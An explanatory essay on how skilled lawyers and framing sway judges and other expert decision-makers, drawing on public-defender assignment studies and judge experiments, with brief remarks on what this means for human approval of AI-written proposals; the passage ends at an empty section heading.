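# How much skilled argument sways expert decision-makers, and what it means for human approval of AI proposals

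## How the effect of advocacy is separated from the merits

Advocacy is making a case to someone who has the power to decide it. Lawyers do it before judges, scientists do it when they apply for grants, and companies do it when they ask a regulator to approve a product. The decision should depend on the merits, meaning the features of the case that ought to decide it under the decision-maker's own standard, but the advocate's skill also affects the result. The size of that effect is hard to measure because good advocates tend to have good cases. Measuring it now also matters for AI models, which write diagnoses, code and research plans that a person must approve.

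### One burglary, two trials

Early on June 3, 1961, someone broke into a poolroom near Panama City, Florida, and took some wine and the coins from the jukebox and cigarette machine. Later that morning, police arrested Clarence Earl Gideon, who had $25.28 in change on him. He asked for a lawyer, but the judge refused, so Gideon defended himself.

In *The Gideon Trials*, Jacob (2014) went through the transcript and found that Gideon's questions mostly strengthened the case against him. His cross-examination let the key witness, Henry Cook, repeat his whole story, that Gideon had been inside the poolroom, left by the back door and got into a cab. Gideon then called a neighbour, Irene Rhodes, who confirmed that he had come out of the alley behind the poolroom and that a partly empty wine bottle stood by the phone booth he used. The jury convicted him, and the judge imposed the maximum sentence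 of five years.

In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled for Gideon, holding that states must provide lawyers for poor defendants in felony cases, and Florida tried him again. The charge, judge and prosecutor were the same, and so was the key witness, Cook. This time Gideon had Fred Turner, one of only two experienced criminal trial lawyers in the circuit. Turner interviewed the witnesses and spent time with Cook's mother to find out more about her son. He removed two prospective jurors he thought hostile. He got Cook to admit that he had stolen a car and that he had denied at the first trial ever being convicted of a felony. In closing, Turner argued that the culprits were Cook's friends and that Cook had been their lookout. The jury acquitted Gideon in less than an hour.

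Turner's attack on Cook rested on a mistake. A juvenile court had dealt with the car theft, so it was not a felony and Cook's earlier denial had been true. Turner did not know this. Jacob thinks it quite likely that Gideon committed the burglary and went free because of Turner's skill.

Jacob had argued Florida's side in the Supreme Court, and much of the account comes from Turner's recollections forty years later. The two juries also heard slightly different evidence. At the second trial, the prosecution failed to call Rhodes, Gideon testified, and a police officer mentioned for the first time that twelve bottles of Coke were missing, which Turner used to suggest that the thieves were younger. The two trials make it plausible that an advocate can turn a case around, but they don't show how often that happens.

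Gideon's jurors were also amateurs. An adjudicator, by contrast, is a trained person who must accept, reject or score a case put by someone else. A judge decides whether the facts meet a legal standard. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside a government agency, may decide whether a dismissed worker qualifies for unemployment benefits. A grant reviewer scores how promising and feasible a research plan is, and a patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious. Training and practice ought to make these people harder to sway than a jury, but they see much of the case through material that an advocate chose and arranged.

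### What a skilled advocate does

An advocate finds evidence, selects which cases to bring, bargains before any decision, and persuades the decision-maker. Turner did all of these except select the case, since the judge appointed him, though Gideon had asked for him by name. The interviews were a search for evidence, and the cross-examination and closing speech were persuasion. In the bargaining, the prosecutor offered to accept a guilty plea in return for the time Gideon had already served, and Turner advised Gideon to take the offer. There is a second verdict to compare with the first only because Gideon refused.

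Of the things a lawyer does, only persuasion, in the strict sense, changes how an adjudicator judges a given body of material. Finding a genuine alibi witness makes the decision more accurate, while accepting only strong cases improves the lawyer's own win record without changing any decision.

In practice, the same advocate often both gathers evidence and tries to persuade the judge. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) describes how students at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run law office, represent people claiming unemployment benefits. The student copies the agency's file, interviews the client, looks for witnesses and prepares the client for questioning. At the hearing, the student asks any questions the judge has not already asked, objects to improper testimony and makes a closing statement. Sometimes the student has the client, rather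 than the office, write to the employer for its records, because a lawyer's letter might remind the employer to come to the hearing with its own lawyer. This tactic keeps the opposition weak without adding evidence or persuading the judge, and a study that recorded only whether each side had a lawyer would miss it.

Most studies of lawyers therefore measure a mixture of effects. They can usually estimate the total advantage of having a better advocate, but not how much of it comes from persuasion.

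### Why raw win rates mislead

The obvious way to measure the effect of advocacy is to compare the win rates of people with and without lawyers, or with better and worse lawyers. Greiner and Pattanayak found dozens of such studies on American civil cases and considered almost none of them reliable, though they note that an unreliable result may still be correct.

Comparing the outcomes of people with and without lawyers can mislead, because judges, clients and lawyers all help determine which cases get a lawyer. About half of the studies of juvenile delinquency hearings find that children with lawyers receive harsher outcomes, such as detention. Judges may be appointing lawyers in the cases where they already expect to lock the child up, which is a likelier explanation than lawyers harming their clients. People who manage to find free legal help are probably more persistent and articulate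 than those who don't, and would do better even without a lawyer. Lawyers also choose their cases. A lawyer who takes a share of the winnings has reason to accept strong cases that need little work, while a legal aid office may turn away cases that are sure to win or lose and concentrate on those where it thinks it can change the outcome.

Statistical adjustment helps only if researchers can observe the differences, and court files rarely record a client's energy or persistence. Some biases also overstate the value of a lawyer while others understate it, so Greiner and Pattanayak decline to guess which error is more common in studies of this kind.

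Settlement adds another distortion. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a fair sample of all disputes, because the parties settle the clear ones. Their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Each side estimates the position of the case with some error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. The case goes to trial when

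P(plaintiff's estimate) − P(defendant's estimate) > (C − S) / J

where C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S their combined cost of settling, and J the damages at stake. Put plainly, the plaintiff has to be more optimistic than the defendant by enough to make a trial worth paying for.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee's 2025 review of the theory and its evidence, gives an example. A plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, while the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) lower. The plaintiff's chance of winning is then 50% by the plaintiff's estimate and 16% by the defendant's, and that gap of 34 percentage points makes a trial likely. If both estimates were two SDs lower, where the defendant is clearly in the right, the sides would disagree about the facts just as much. But they would put the plaintiff's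 chance at 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points, and they would settle.

The evidence mostly confirms that selection happens, though not always in this form. Klerman and Lee regard a study by Studdert and Mello (2007) as perhaps the best test. Experts read the files of both settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims without one. Weak claims, rather than close ones, were therefore overrepresented at trial. This fits models in which one side knows more than the other, so a doctor who knows there was an error accepts the settlement offer. In thirteenth-century private criminal prosecutions, the contested cases tended to be the stronger ones. When judges began taking jury verdicts even in cases the parties had settled, juries found guilt in 37% of the settled cases and 82% of the contested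 ones. A study of New York contingent-fee cases found hardly any selection.

Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will tend to win half of all trials whatever the law is. If that held exactly, trial records would be useless for judging lawyers. A brilliant lawyer and a mediocre one would each win about half their trials, and the brilliant one's advantage would appear only in settlements. Nearly all the studies Klerman and Lee review find win rates other than 50%, and those rates vary with the quality of the cases. Plaintiffs in employment discrimination suits, for example, win less often during recessions, when people who cannot find new work probably bring weaker claims. Trial win rates therefore provide some information about merits and lawyers, but they don't measure either directly.

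### Designs that get round the problem

The most direct way to separate the effect of advocacy from the merits is to assign advocates at random. Better and worse advocates then get equally strong cases, on average. Some courts already assign defence lawyers roughly at random, so researchers can use their records instead of running an experiment.

Greiner and Pattanayak ran a randomized trial at a Harvard legal aid office. The office had more requests for help than it could meet, so they randomly chose which of 207 eligible callers to offer representation. Of the 78 callers who received an offer, 76% won before an administrative law judge, compared with 72% of the 129 who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but its margin of error is, by a rough calculation, 12 points or more either way, so a moderate benefit remains quite possible. The evidence was clearer that offers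 delayed the proceedings, by about two weeks.

The experiment randomised offers, and some callers who received no offer found a lawyer elsewhere, which shrinks the measured difference. All the participants had also shown the initiative to telephone for help. The effect could be small even if the students argued well, since the issues may have been simple or the judges good at drawing out the facts themselves. These cases could not settle, so the effect excludes bargaining but still combines finding evidence and persuading.

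Researchers can better separate the effect of advocacy from the merits by having different advocates argue the same case. Gideon's trials were an accidental and imperfect version of this. In a deliberate version, researchers give several advocates an identical file and show their arguments to comparable adjudicators. Advocates then can't gain by choosing cases or finding a new witness, though they can still choose which points to press or omit. The test is less realistic than a trial, because adjudicators in a staged case know that nobody will go to prison.

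The narrowest design changes only the wording and keeps the content the same, as when editors polish a research paper without changing its results. This isolates the effect of style but probably understates what a good advocate can do, because much of the skill lies in deciding what to argue. The design also works only if the content stays the same. An editor who clarifies a confusing description of a method gives the reviewer better information about the merits, so a higher score may be correct.

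| Comparison | Case selection | Bargaining | Finding evidence | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rates | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Random assignment of advocates | Removed | Included, unless cases cannot settle | Included | Included |
| Same case, different advocates | Removed | Removed | Removed if the file is fixed | Included |
| Same content, different wording | Removed | Removed | Removed | Wording only |

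A large effect under random assignment and a small one from rewording can therefore both be right.

### A model for comparing effects

Economists have long treated a lawsuit as a contest in which both truth and effort count. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, made success depend on how far the defendant was really at fault and on the effort invested on each side. They defined justice as a match between the defendant's fault and the plaintiff's success, and concluded that achieving it depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. Replacing effort with skill gives a simple model that suits grant panels and patent offices as well as courts:

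logit P(approve) = a + m × merit + b × skill − c × opponent's skill

P(approve) is the chance of a favourable decision. The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Merit and skill are measured in standard deviations (SDs) from the average, so an advocate with a skill of 1 is better than about 84% of advocates if skill follows a normal distribution. The term a is the log-odds of approval for an average case with average advocates, and it includes the effect of the adjudicator's leniency. The weight of the merits is m, the gain in log-odds from an advocate one SD better is b, and the loss from an opponent one SD better is c. Where nobody argues the other side, as in most grant applications, the last term is omitted.

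The advocacy effect is the change in the chance of approval when the advocate's skill rises and the merits stay the same. Even with b fixed, that change depends on the case's initial chance of approval. If b were 0.5, for example, an advocate one SD better would raise a 50% chance to 62%, a 90% chance to about 94%, and a 99% chance to 99.4%. The effect is largest in close cases, where the merits leave the adjudicator near indifference. The same curve shape produced the 34-point and two-point gaps in the settlement example. It also means that if trials over-represent close cases, they will tend to overstate how much advocacy matters across all disputes.

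That pattern comes partly from the choice of equation. In reality b may differ between strong cases and hopeless ones, and only data can settle that. What the equation offers is a way to compare effects that start from different approval rates. For small changes,

Δlog-odds ≈ Δp / [p(1−p)]

where p is the starting rate and Δp the change. A gain of 5 points from a base of 50% comes to 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. The same 5 points from a base of 90% come to 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56, because few refusals remain and the advocate has eliminated half of them. The shortcut is rough near the extremes: taking logarithms directly gives 0.75 for the step from 90% to 95%. The difference between 72% and 76% in the unemployment hearings comes to about 0.20, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. Without the base rate no conversion is possible, and a bare "five points" could describe a modest effect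 or a large one.

### Approving more, and judging worse

Skilled advocacy can damage decisions in two ways that an overall approval rate does not distinguish. A reviewer who approves 80 of 100 good proposals and 20 of 100 bad ones has a false approval rate (the share of bad proposals approved) of 20%.

Suppose every proposal is now better argued, which adds 1 to the log-odds of approval for each group. The reviewer approves about 92 of the good proposals and 40 of the bad. False approvals have doubled, but the two groups are as far apart in log-odds as before, so the reviewer's discrimination, the ability to tell good proposals from bad whatever share is approved overall, has not changed. Raising the approval threshold by the same amount would restore the original decisions.

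Suppose instead that clever argument makes good and bad proposals harder to tell apart, and the reviewer approves 65 good proposals and 35 bad ones. The total is still 100 out of 200, so the approval rate alone would not show the change. Discrimination has fallen, and changing the threshold will not restore it, because a stricter reviewer would stop some of the bad proposals but also reject more of the good ones.

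The effect of skilled advocacy on decisions depends on which cases the skilled advocates argue. If strong cases attract strong advocates, a well-argued case is slightly more likely to be a good one, so an adjudicator has some reason to respond to polish. If skill is unrelated to merit, it adds noise to decisions. If weak cases get the best advocates, good and bad cases become harder to tell apart. This matters for sign-off, a person's approval of an AI system's proposal before it takes effect, because when one model writes every proposal, the bad ones may be as well argued as the good ones.

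## How much better lawyers change court outcomes

The clearest evidence on how much lawyers matter comes from American courts that assign them in rotation to defendants who cannot afford one. Which lawyer a defendant gets matters a good deal, but mostly before a judge or jury decides the case.

### Public defenders and appointed private lawyers

In April 1993, Philadelphia began sending every fifth poor defendant in a murder case to the Defender Association, a nonprofit office of salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers, paid by the county, for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012) compared the outcomes of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Anderson and Heaton estimated that having a public defender cut the chance of a murder conviction by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%, or about two and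 a half years.

Many defendants changed lawyers after the rotation. The Defender Association cannot take a client if, for example, it has already represented a witness in the case, and some defendants find the money to hire a lawyer. Only 59% of those first assigned a public defender still had one at their formal arraignment, while 16% of those first assigned a private lawyer had a public defender by then. Comparing defendants by their later lawyer would mislead if those in more serious cases were more likely to switch, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by first assignment and scaled up the difference. Of the defendants first assigned a private lawyer, 26.2% got life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned a public defender. That gap is 6.7 percentage points, but the first assignment changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants, so the effect of actually having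 a public defender is 6.7/0.44, or about 15 points. Adjusting for the charges and the defendants' records brings it to 16 points, which is the 62% reduction.

The effect on life sentences holds up well. The evidence for a fall in murder convictions is weaker. The fall is 11 points with those adjustments but only 5 without them, and it is not statistically significant after correcting for testing many outcomes at once. About 80% of defendants in both groups were convicted of something. Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty 21 points more often, from a base of 28%. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to a lesser charge and so avoid a life sentence. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association until 2004, though not in its homicide unit, but the outcomes come from court records.

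The study also shows that ordinary comparisons can badly understate a lawyer's effect. When Anderson and Heaton ignored the rotation and adjusted only for the differences they could observe, the estimated effect on life sentences fell from 16 percentage points to 5.

Federal courts divide poor defendants in a similar way between salaried public defenders and private "panel" lawyers, who charge by the hour. Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, studied about 45,000 cases from 1997 to 2001, after discarding districts where the assignment did not look random. Defendants with panel lawyers had expected sentences nearly eight months longer than those with public defenders. Their conviction rate was only 0.3 percentage points higher, but almost 97% of defendants were convicted, so the difference equals about a tenth of the share who were not.

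When San Francisco police arrest several people for the same crime, the public defender's office avoids representing more than one of them because their interests may clash. The others get private lawyers from a rotating list. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov compared 7,164 of these co-defendants. Those with public defenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be convicted (the average was 61%) and 1.8 points less likely to go to prison (the average was 8%). The comparison holds the crime, the police work and usually the courtroom constant.

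Lawyers were not assigned strictly at random. A public defender had about an hour before the hearing to read the file, talk to the defendants and choose which one to represent. The head of the office said his lawyers tried to take the person in the most trouble, while representatives of the local bar association, which runs the private list, suspected them of taking the easiest case. Shem-Tov found no difference between the two groups of defendants in age, race, criminal record or seriousness of the charges, so neither habit can have been strong. The true effect may be larger than the estimate, because when a public defender gets key evidence thrown out, the co-defendant benefits too, which narrows the gap between them.

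### How much one lawyer differs from another

These three studies compare ways of organising lawyers, so they do not isolate the effect of a lawyer's skill. Public defenders have colleagues to consult and often investigators on hand, which may explain part of the gap between the two systems. Measuring the effect of skill requires comparing many lawyers who work under the same terms and draw from the same pool of cases.

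The public defender's office in Las Vegas assigned cases almost at random, because it fixed its lawyers' hearing dates months ahead, before anyone knew which cases would come up on those dates. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) followed 76 of its lawyers through 11,866 felony cases. Overall, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th lowered that rate by 14 percentage points. The paper gives two different figures for the same comparison's effect on sentence length, 1.2 months and 5.8 months, so the incarceration rate is safer to rely on. A follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), found that taking into account which lawyer had the case doubled the share of the variation in sentences it could explain.

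The most detailed evidence comes from Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. Private lawyers there join an alphabetical list and take the next misdemeanour case when their turn comes. In *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) analysed 20,895 charges handled by 180 lawyers from 2013 to 2022. They excluded cases that might not have been randomly assigned, such as those where a judge had overruled the list or the defendant might have requested a Spanish speaker. Courts dismissed 53% of the charges, and 33% led to jail.

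Mikdash and colleagues borrowed a method that economists use to rate schoolteachers. They scored each lawyer by how often the lawyer's clients got a dismissal, after adjusting for the charge, the defendant, the court and the month. A lawyer's score for any month used only cases from other months, so that the same lucky result could not both raise the score and count as an effect of the lawyer's quality. They also pulled the scores of lawyers with few cases towards the average, because a short run of good results may be luck. The scores were unrelated to the defendants' age, sex, record or charges, as one would expect if the wheel assigned lawyers at random.

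A lawyer one standard deviation (SD) better raised the chance of dismissal by 2.4 percentage points. From a base of 53%, that is about 0.10 in log-odds. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance by 6 points. Better lawyers also lowered the chance of jail by just under one point per SD. Their effect on the length of jail sentences was too small to distinguish from zero.

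The gap between 10th- and 90th-percentile lawyers is more than twice as large in Las Vegas as in Travis County, but part of the difference may be statistical. With about 156 cases each, some Las Vegas lawyers would look better than others by luck alone. If the 14 points come from the lawyers' raw averages, the study's test of whether lawyers differ implies that about 40% of the variance is noise. Removing that noise would reduce the gap to roughly 11 points. The Travis County estimate is probably too low, because pulling uncertain scores towards the average narrows their spread. The true spread among lawyers is likely to be wider than 2.4 points per SD. Together, the studies suggest that a lawyer one SD better shifts the log-odds by 0.1 to 0.2.

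The table puts the main results on one scale. The last column shows the size of the shift in the client's favour. The Las Vegas figures are based on the assumption that lawyers' results follow a normal distribution, and the row gives them with and without the correction for luck.

| Court | Comparison | Outcome | Base rate | Change | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, murder | Public defender instead of appointed lawyer | Life sentence | 26% | −16 points | 1.15 |
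| Philadelphia, murder | Public defender instead of appointed lawyer | Murder conviction | 57% | −11 points | 0.44 |
| Federal courts | Public defender instead of panel lawyer | Any conviction | 97% | −0.3 points | 0.10 |
| San Francisco, co-defendants | Public defender instead of appointed lawyer | Any conviction | 61% | −3.9 points | 0.16 |
| Las Vegas, felonies | Lawyer one SD better | Jail or prison | 39% | −4 to −5.5 points | 0.18 to 0.23 |
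| Travis County, misdemeanours | Lawyer one SD better | Dismissal | 53% | +2.4 points | 0.10 |

Clients would struggle to pick out the better lawyers in advance. In Travis County, lawyers with higher scores had less experience and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Race, experience and law school together explained only 8% of the variation in scores. In Las Vegas, by contrast, ten more years in the office shortened the average sentence by 17%, though where a lawyer went to law school made no measurable difference. Iyengar found that federal defenders, who performed better than panel lawyers, had more experience and had gone to better law schools.

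The conflict probably arises from which lawyers choose to take appointed cases. The average court-appointed lawyer in Travis County had 21 years of experience. A lawyer who still takes low-paid misdemeanour cases at that stage may have struggled to attract paying clients, while a good young lawyer may take them for a few years to learn the trade. The same pattern appears in San Francisco, where the typical client of an appointed lawyer had a lawyer with 22 years of experience, compared with six for the typical client of a public defender. In the Las Vegas office, all the lawyers were salaried staff doing the same job, so comparing them by experience comes closer to measuring what lawyers learn from practice.

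### Ability and effort

A score based on results cannot separate a lawyer's talent from hard work. The difference matters here because advocacy skill means the ability to win favourable decisions, and a talented lawyer who does not prepare will win few of them.

Philadelphia's private lawyers had little financial reason to prepare murder cases thoroughly, because extra preparation earned them nothing. They got a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus $200 to $400 for each further day in court. A week-long trial could earn them as much as all their preparation. Anderson and Heaton calculated that a lawyer who spent 1,889 hours on a case, the average for federal death-penalty trials, would have earned just over $2 an hour at Philadelphia's rates.

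The private lawyers also depended on judges for their next appointment. The court paid lawyers' fees from its own budget, and judges had crowded calendars, so a lawyer who asked for several experts and filed many motions might worry about getting another case. Public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs and could hire experts without asking a judge for the money. Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges and lawyers and heard that public defenders spent much more time with their clients. One private lawyer called time with the client "highly overrated", but the interviews also suggested that it built the trust needed to persuade a young defendant to accept a plea bargain.

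*Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) gets closer to separating effort from ability, because it follows the same lawyers under different pay. It examined 64,209 felony charges in Bexar County (San Antonio), Texas, where most criminal lawyers represent both paying and court-assigned clients in the same year. For an assigned client who pleaded guilty, a lawyer could collect a flat fee of about $500, which covers two and a half hours of work at the local market rate of $200 an hour.

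Agan and colleagues found that clients with assigned lawyers were 18.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted than clients who paid for their own. Differences in the cases and the defendants explained about 44% of the gap. Another 46%, or roughly 8 points, remained when they compared similar cases that the same lawyer handled in the same year. The share explained by worse lawyers taking assigned work was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

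Several other findings suggest that the lawyers tried less hard for assigned clients. They finished assigned cases 13% faster, and in a 2010 survey they reported spending fewer hours on them and filing fewer motions. In 2009 the county began paying flat fees for dismissed cases too, so a guilty plea was no longer the main way to collect one. Outcomes for assigned clients then improved slightly. Paying clients often choose lawyers of their own race or gender, or with an office nearby, but Agan and colleagues found little sign that clients do better with such lawyers.

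Defendants were not randomly assigned to pay, however, and those who can raise several thousand dollars may also have steadier jobs, more helpful families or more winnable cases. Statistical adjustment will miss some of these differences. Taken at face value, the 8 points are worth about 0.35 in log-odds, more than three times the effect of a lawyer one SD better in Travis County. How hard the lawyer works may therefore matter more than which lawyer it is. But effort cannot explain everything, because public defenders in San Francisco did better than appointed lawyers even though guidelines there call for the two to earn about the same. Differences in the lawyers' backgrounds could account for almost all of the public defenders' advantage in convictions, although that estimate is imprecise.

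### Bargaining with prosecutors

Most of the measured advantage of a good lawyer comes from dealings with prosecutors. In Las Vegas, far fewer than 5% of felony cases went to trial, so trials could not have produced a gap of 11 or 14 percentage points in the incarceration rate, even if the best lawyers had won every trial and the worst had lost every one. For every ten years of experience, lawyers in the office were 3.7 points less likely to let a client plead guilty to the original charge.

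Iyengar attributed a little more than half of the eight-month gap in federal sentences to how well the lawyers negotiated pleas and sentences, and a little less than half to their choice of which cases to plead and which to take to trial. Panel lawyers were more than eight percentage points less likely to get their clients a plea to a lesser charge. The gap was widest for drug and weapons offences, where mandatory sentences leave judges little discretion. A lawyer who wants a shorter sentence in those cases has to persuade the prosecutor to change the charge.

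The Travis County evidence on this point is narrower because it concerns a difference between Black and white defendants. A lawyer one standard deviation better raised the chance of dismissal by 4 points for Black defendants and 2 points for white ones. Having one of the top 10% of lawyers increased the extra benefit to Black defendants by about 8 points. These lawyers did not file noticeably more motions for Black clients or take more of their cases to trial, though the estimate for motions is imprecise. The extra benefit came almost entirely from dismissals before trial, and the cases ended 25 to 36 days sooner. Mikdash and colleagues concluded that judges and jurors were unlikely to be responsible, and that skill in dealing with prosecutors was a better explanation.

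The extra benefit also depended on how much room the evidence left for argument. For charges that are hard to prove, such as disorderly conduct or making a false report, a top lawyer raised the dismissal rate by 15 percentage points more for Black defendants than for white ones. For charges that usually rest on clear evidence, such as drug possession or driving without a valid licence, the extra benefit was less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The shape of the log-odds curve probably can't explain this difference, because about half of charges were dismissed both in the hard-to-prove group and overall. Lawyers seem to have more influence where the law or the facts are ambiguous, at least for these defendants and lawyers.

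Talking a prosecutor into dropping a charge also means persuading a trained professional, but one who is the other side in the dispute. A prosecutor may drop a weak charge because of a good argument, new evidence, a heavy caseload or the prospect of facing a formidable opponent at trial, and court records list the dismissal without the reason.

### What the studies can say about judges

Judges still influence many of these outcomes. They rule on motions to exclude evidence and sentence people who have pleaded guilty. They also affect plea bargains indirectly, because a prosecutor who expects a lawyer to do well in front of the judge has reason to offer that lawyer's client a better deal. Some of what looks like bargaining skill may therefore come from a reputation for persuading courts.

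Comparing only the cases that went to trial would not isolate the effect of persuasion in court. Philadelphia's public defenders must have had a lower conviction rate at trial than the private lawyers, since their clients pleaded guilty more often but were convicted about as often overall. The public defenders may have argued better, or they may have judged better which cases to take to trial. Anderson and Heaton could not tell which, because deciding whether to go to trial is part of the lawyer's work.

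Unemployment benefit hearings are a closer test of how lawyers affect judges' decisions, because the parties cannot settle. Greiner and Pattanayak's randomised trial in these hearings found that an offer of help from Harvard law students made only a small and uncertain difference. This result is compatible with the large effects in Philadelphia because the two studies measured different things. The students had no chance to bargain, and the judges may have drawn out the facts without them. The Philadelphia study compared well-resourced specialists with lawyers whose pay discouraged preparation.

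The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect the size of its own estimate, about 0.20 in log-odds, which is as large as the effect of a lawyer one SD better in Las Vegas. By a standard calculation, that would take about 1,900 people in each group, and the trial had 207 in total. The trial is good evidence against a benefit as large as the fall in Philadelphia's life sentences, but it cannot rule out the smaller effects found in Travis County or San Francisco.

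The studies also don't show whether better lawyers make decisions more accurate. A lawyer who gets a charge dismissed may have exposed a false accusation or helped a guilty client escape, and either one counts as a success in the records. To measure how well the court tells good cases from bad ones, researchers would need to know which defendants were guilty.

None of these studies gave two lawyers the same case file, either. Every result in the table could have occurred if judges ignored eloquence completely, as long as the better lawyers found better evidence and struck better bargains. The results could also have occurred if judges were easy to sway but rarely got to decide.

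## How framing, briefs and oral argument move judges

Experiments on judges come closer to isolating persuasion than court records do. Researchers write up a case, change one detail that should not affect the ruling, and compare the decisions of judges who read different versions.

### Demands and hopeless motions

Naming a number is one of an advocate's simplest tools in a dispute over money. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for anchoring and four other common errors of judgment, and found all five.

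One case concerned an electrician who lost the use of his legs when a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him. The judges had to set his damages, but some first had to rule on the delivery company's motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. The motion had almost no chance of success, and all but two of the judges who ruled on it rejected it. It still lowered the average award by 29%, from $1,249,000 among judges who did not see the motion to $882,000 among those who did (Guthrie, 2007, *Misjudging*).

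Plaintiffs can use anchoring too. In a later experiment, 75 judges set damages for a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm. About half learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, a figure judges are supposed to ignore at trial. The rest learned only that he wanted a lot of money. The demand raised the median award from $700,000 to $1 million and the mean from $808,000 to $2.2 million. The median is the better guide to a typical judge because a few huge awards can pull up the mean.

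Anchoring has held up well in other research. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki, confirmed that numbers in the background of a case influence damages and prison terms, though probably more in some conditions than in others. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results from many settings, puts the average effect at 0.83 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after a correction for unpublished null results. But the results vary widely, and the effect is weak or absent when people happen to see a number and don't compare it with what they are estimating. A judge has to consider a lawyer's demand, which makes it harder to ignore.

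In real courtrooms, it is harder to tell influence from agreement. In a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni, judges setting bail said they weighed the crime, the defendant's record and ties to the community, but they relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, caution that prosecutors and judges may care about the same factors. They still think the recommendation itself influences judges, partly because Ebbesen and Konečni found the same reliance on it in controlled hypothetical cases.

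Advocates can also describe the same fact in different ways, which psychologists call framing. Bankruptcy judges' willingness to approve the same reorganisation plan depended on whether the materials described it in terms of gains or losses. Judges also reacted differently to a forensic match with a probability of "0.1%" and one with a probability of "1 in 1,000". These experiments isolate the effect of wording because the two versions mean the same thing. Guthrie and colleagues found that magistrate judges were also affected by framing, but somewhat less than lay people.

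### Sympathetic clients

Lawyers also try to make the judge like their client. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie tested whether this works in six experiments with about 1,800 judges. In one, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card. Half the judges read that he wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and the rest read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it. His motive had no bearing on the legal question, but 56% of judges ruled for the father and 40% for the man hired by the cartel.

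The table gives the results of the five experiments in which judges had to make a yes-or-no ruling. Each percentage is the share of judges who ruled for the party described, and the last column gives the difference in log-odds.

| Judges | Legal question | Less sympathetic party | More sympathetic party | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 508 state and federal judges | Does the forged visa count as a forged identification card? | Cartel's hired man: 40% | Father of a sick child: 56% | 0.66 |
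| 138 New York and Canadian judges | Can a doctor's statement obtained after arrest excuse marijuana possession? | Unemployed 19-year-old on probation: 54% | Accountant dying of cancer: 84% | 1.51 |
| 231 Minnesota judges | May a jail strip-search every new inmate? (individual lawsuit) | Armed robber: 50% | Student protester: 84% | 1.65 |
| Same group | Same question (class action) | Armed robber: 51% | Student protester: 65% | 0.59 |
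| 201 bankruptcy judges | Should the court cancel a credit card debt the debtor could never repay? | Spring-break traveller: 32% | Visitor to a sick mother: 52% | 0.85 |
| 366 state and administrative judges | Should the court exclude drugs found after a questionable drug test? | Heroin user: 45% | Marijuana user: 56% | 0.42 |

These differences are several times larger than the 0.1 to 0.2 gained from having a lawyer one standard deviation better in Las Vegas or Travis County. But a lawyer cannot turn a hired criminal into a desperate father, only choose what to stress about the client, and the other side will usually bring up the rest. These were also close cases, where any influence has its largest effect. The 16-point gap in the visa case means most judges would have ruled the same way for either man.

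Some of the gaps may also reflect the legal merits. The marijuana law in the experiment covered patients with a "serious or debilitating" condition. The accountant had bone cancer, while the 19-year-old had occasional mild seizures that his doctor did not consider debilitating, so a judge may have had a legal reason to treat them differently. In the bankruptcy case, a trip to nurse a sick mother might look like weaker evidence of fraud than a beach holiday. The merits are less likely to explain the gap in the visa case, because the two men did the same thing for the same immediate purpose.

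The class action result is the closest to a choice that advocates make in practice. The student could sue for herself or on behalf of everyone the jail had searched. She was challenging the whole policy either way, so the constitutional question was the same, but judges' support for her fell from 84% to 65% when she represented a class. Support for the robber did not change. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the class action reminded judges of the other people the jail had to search, many of whom were more like the robber. The difference between the effect on the student and the effect on the robber was only marginally significant. If the difference is real, an opposing lawyer could weaken a sympathetic story by pointing to the other people a ruling would affect.

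### When judges resisted

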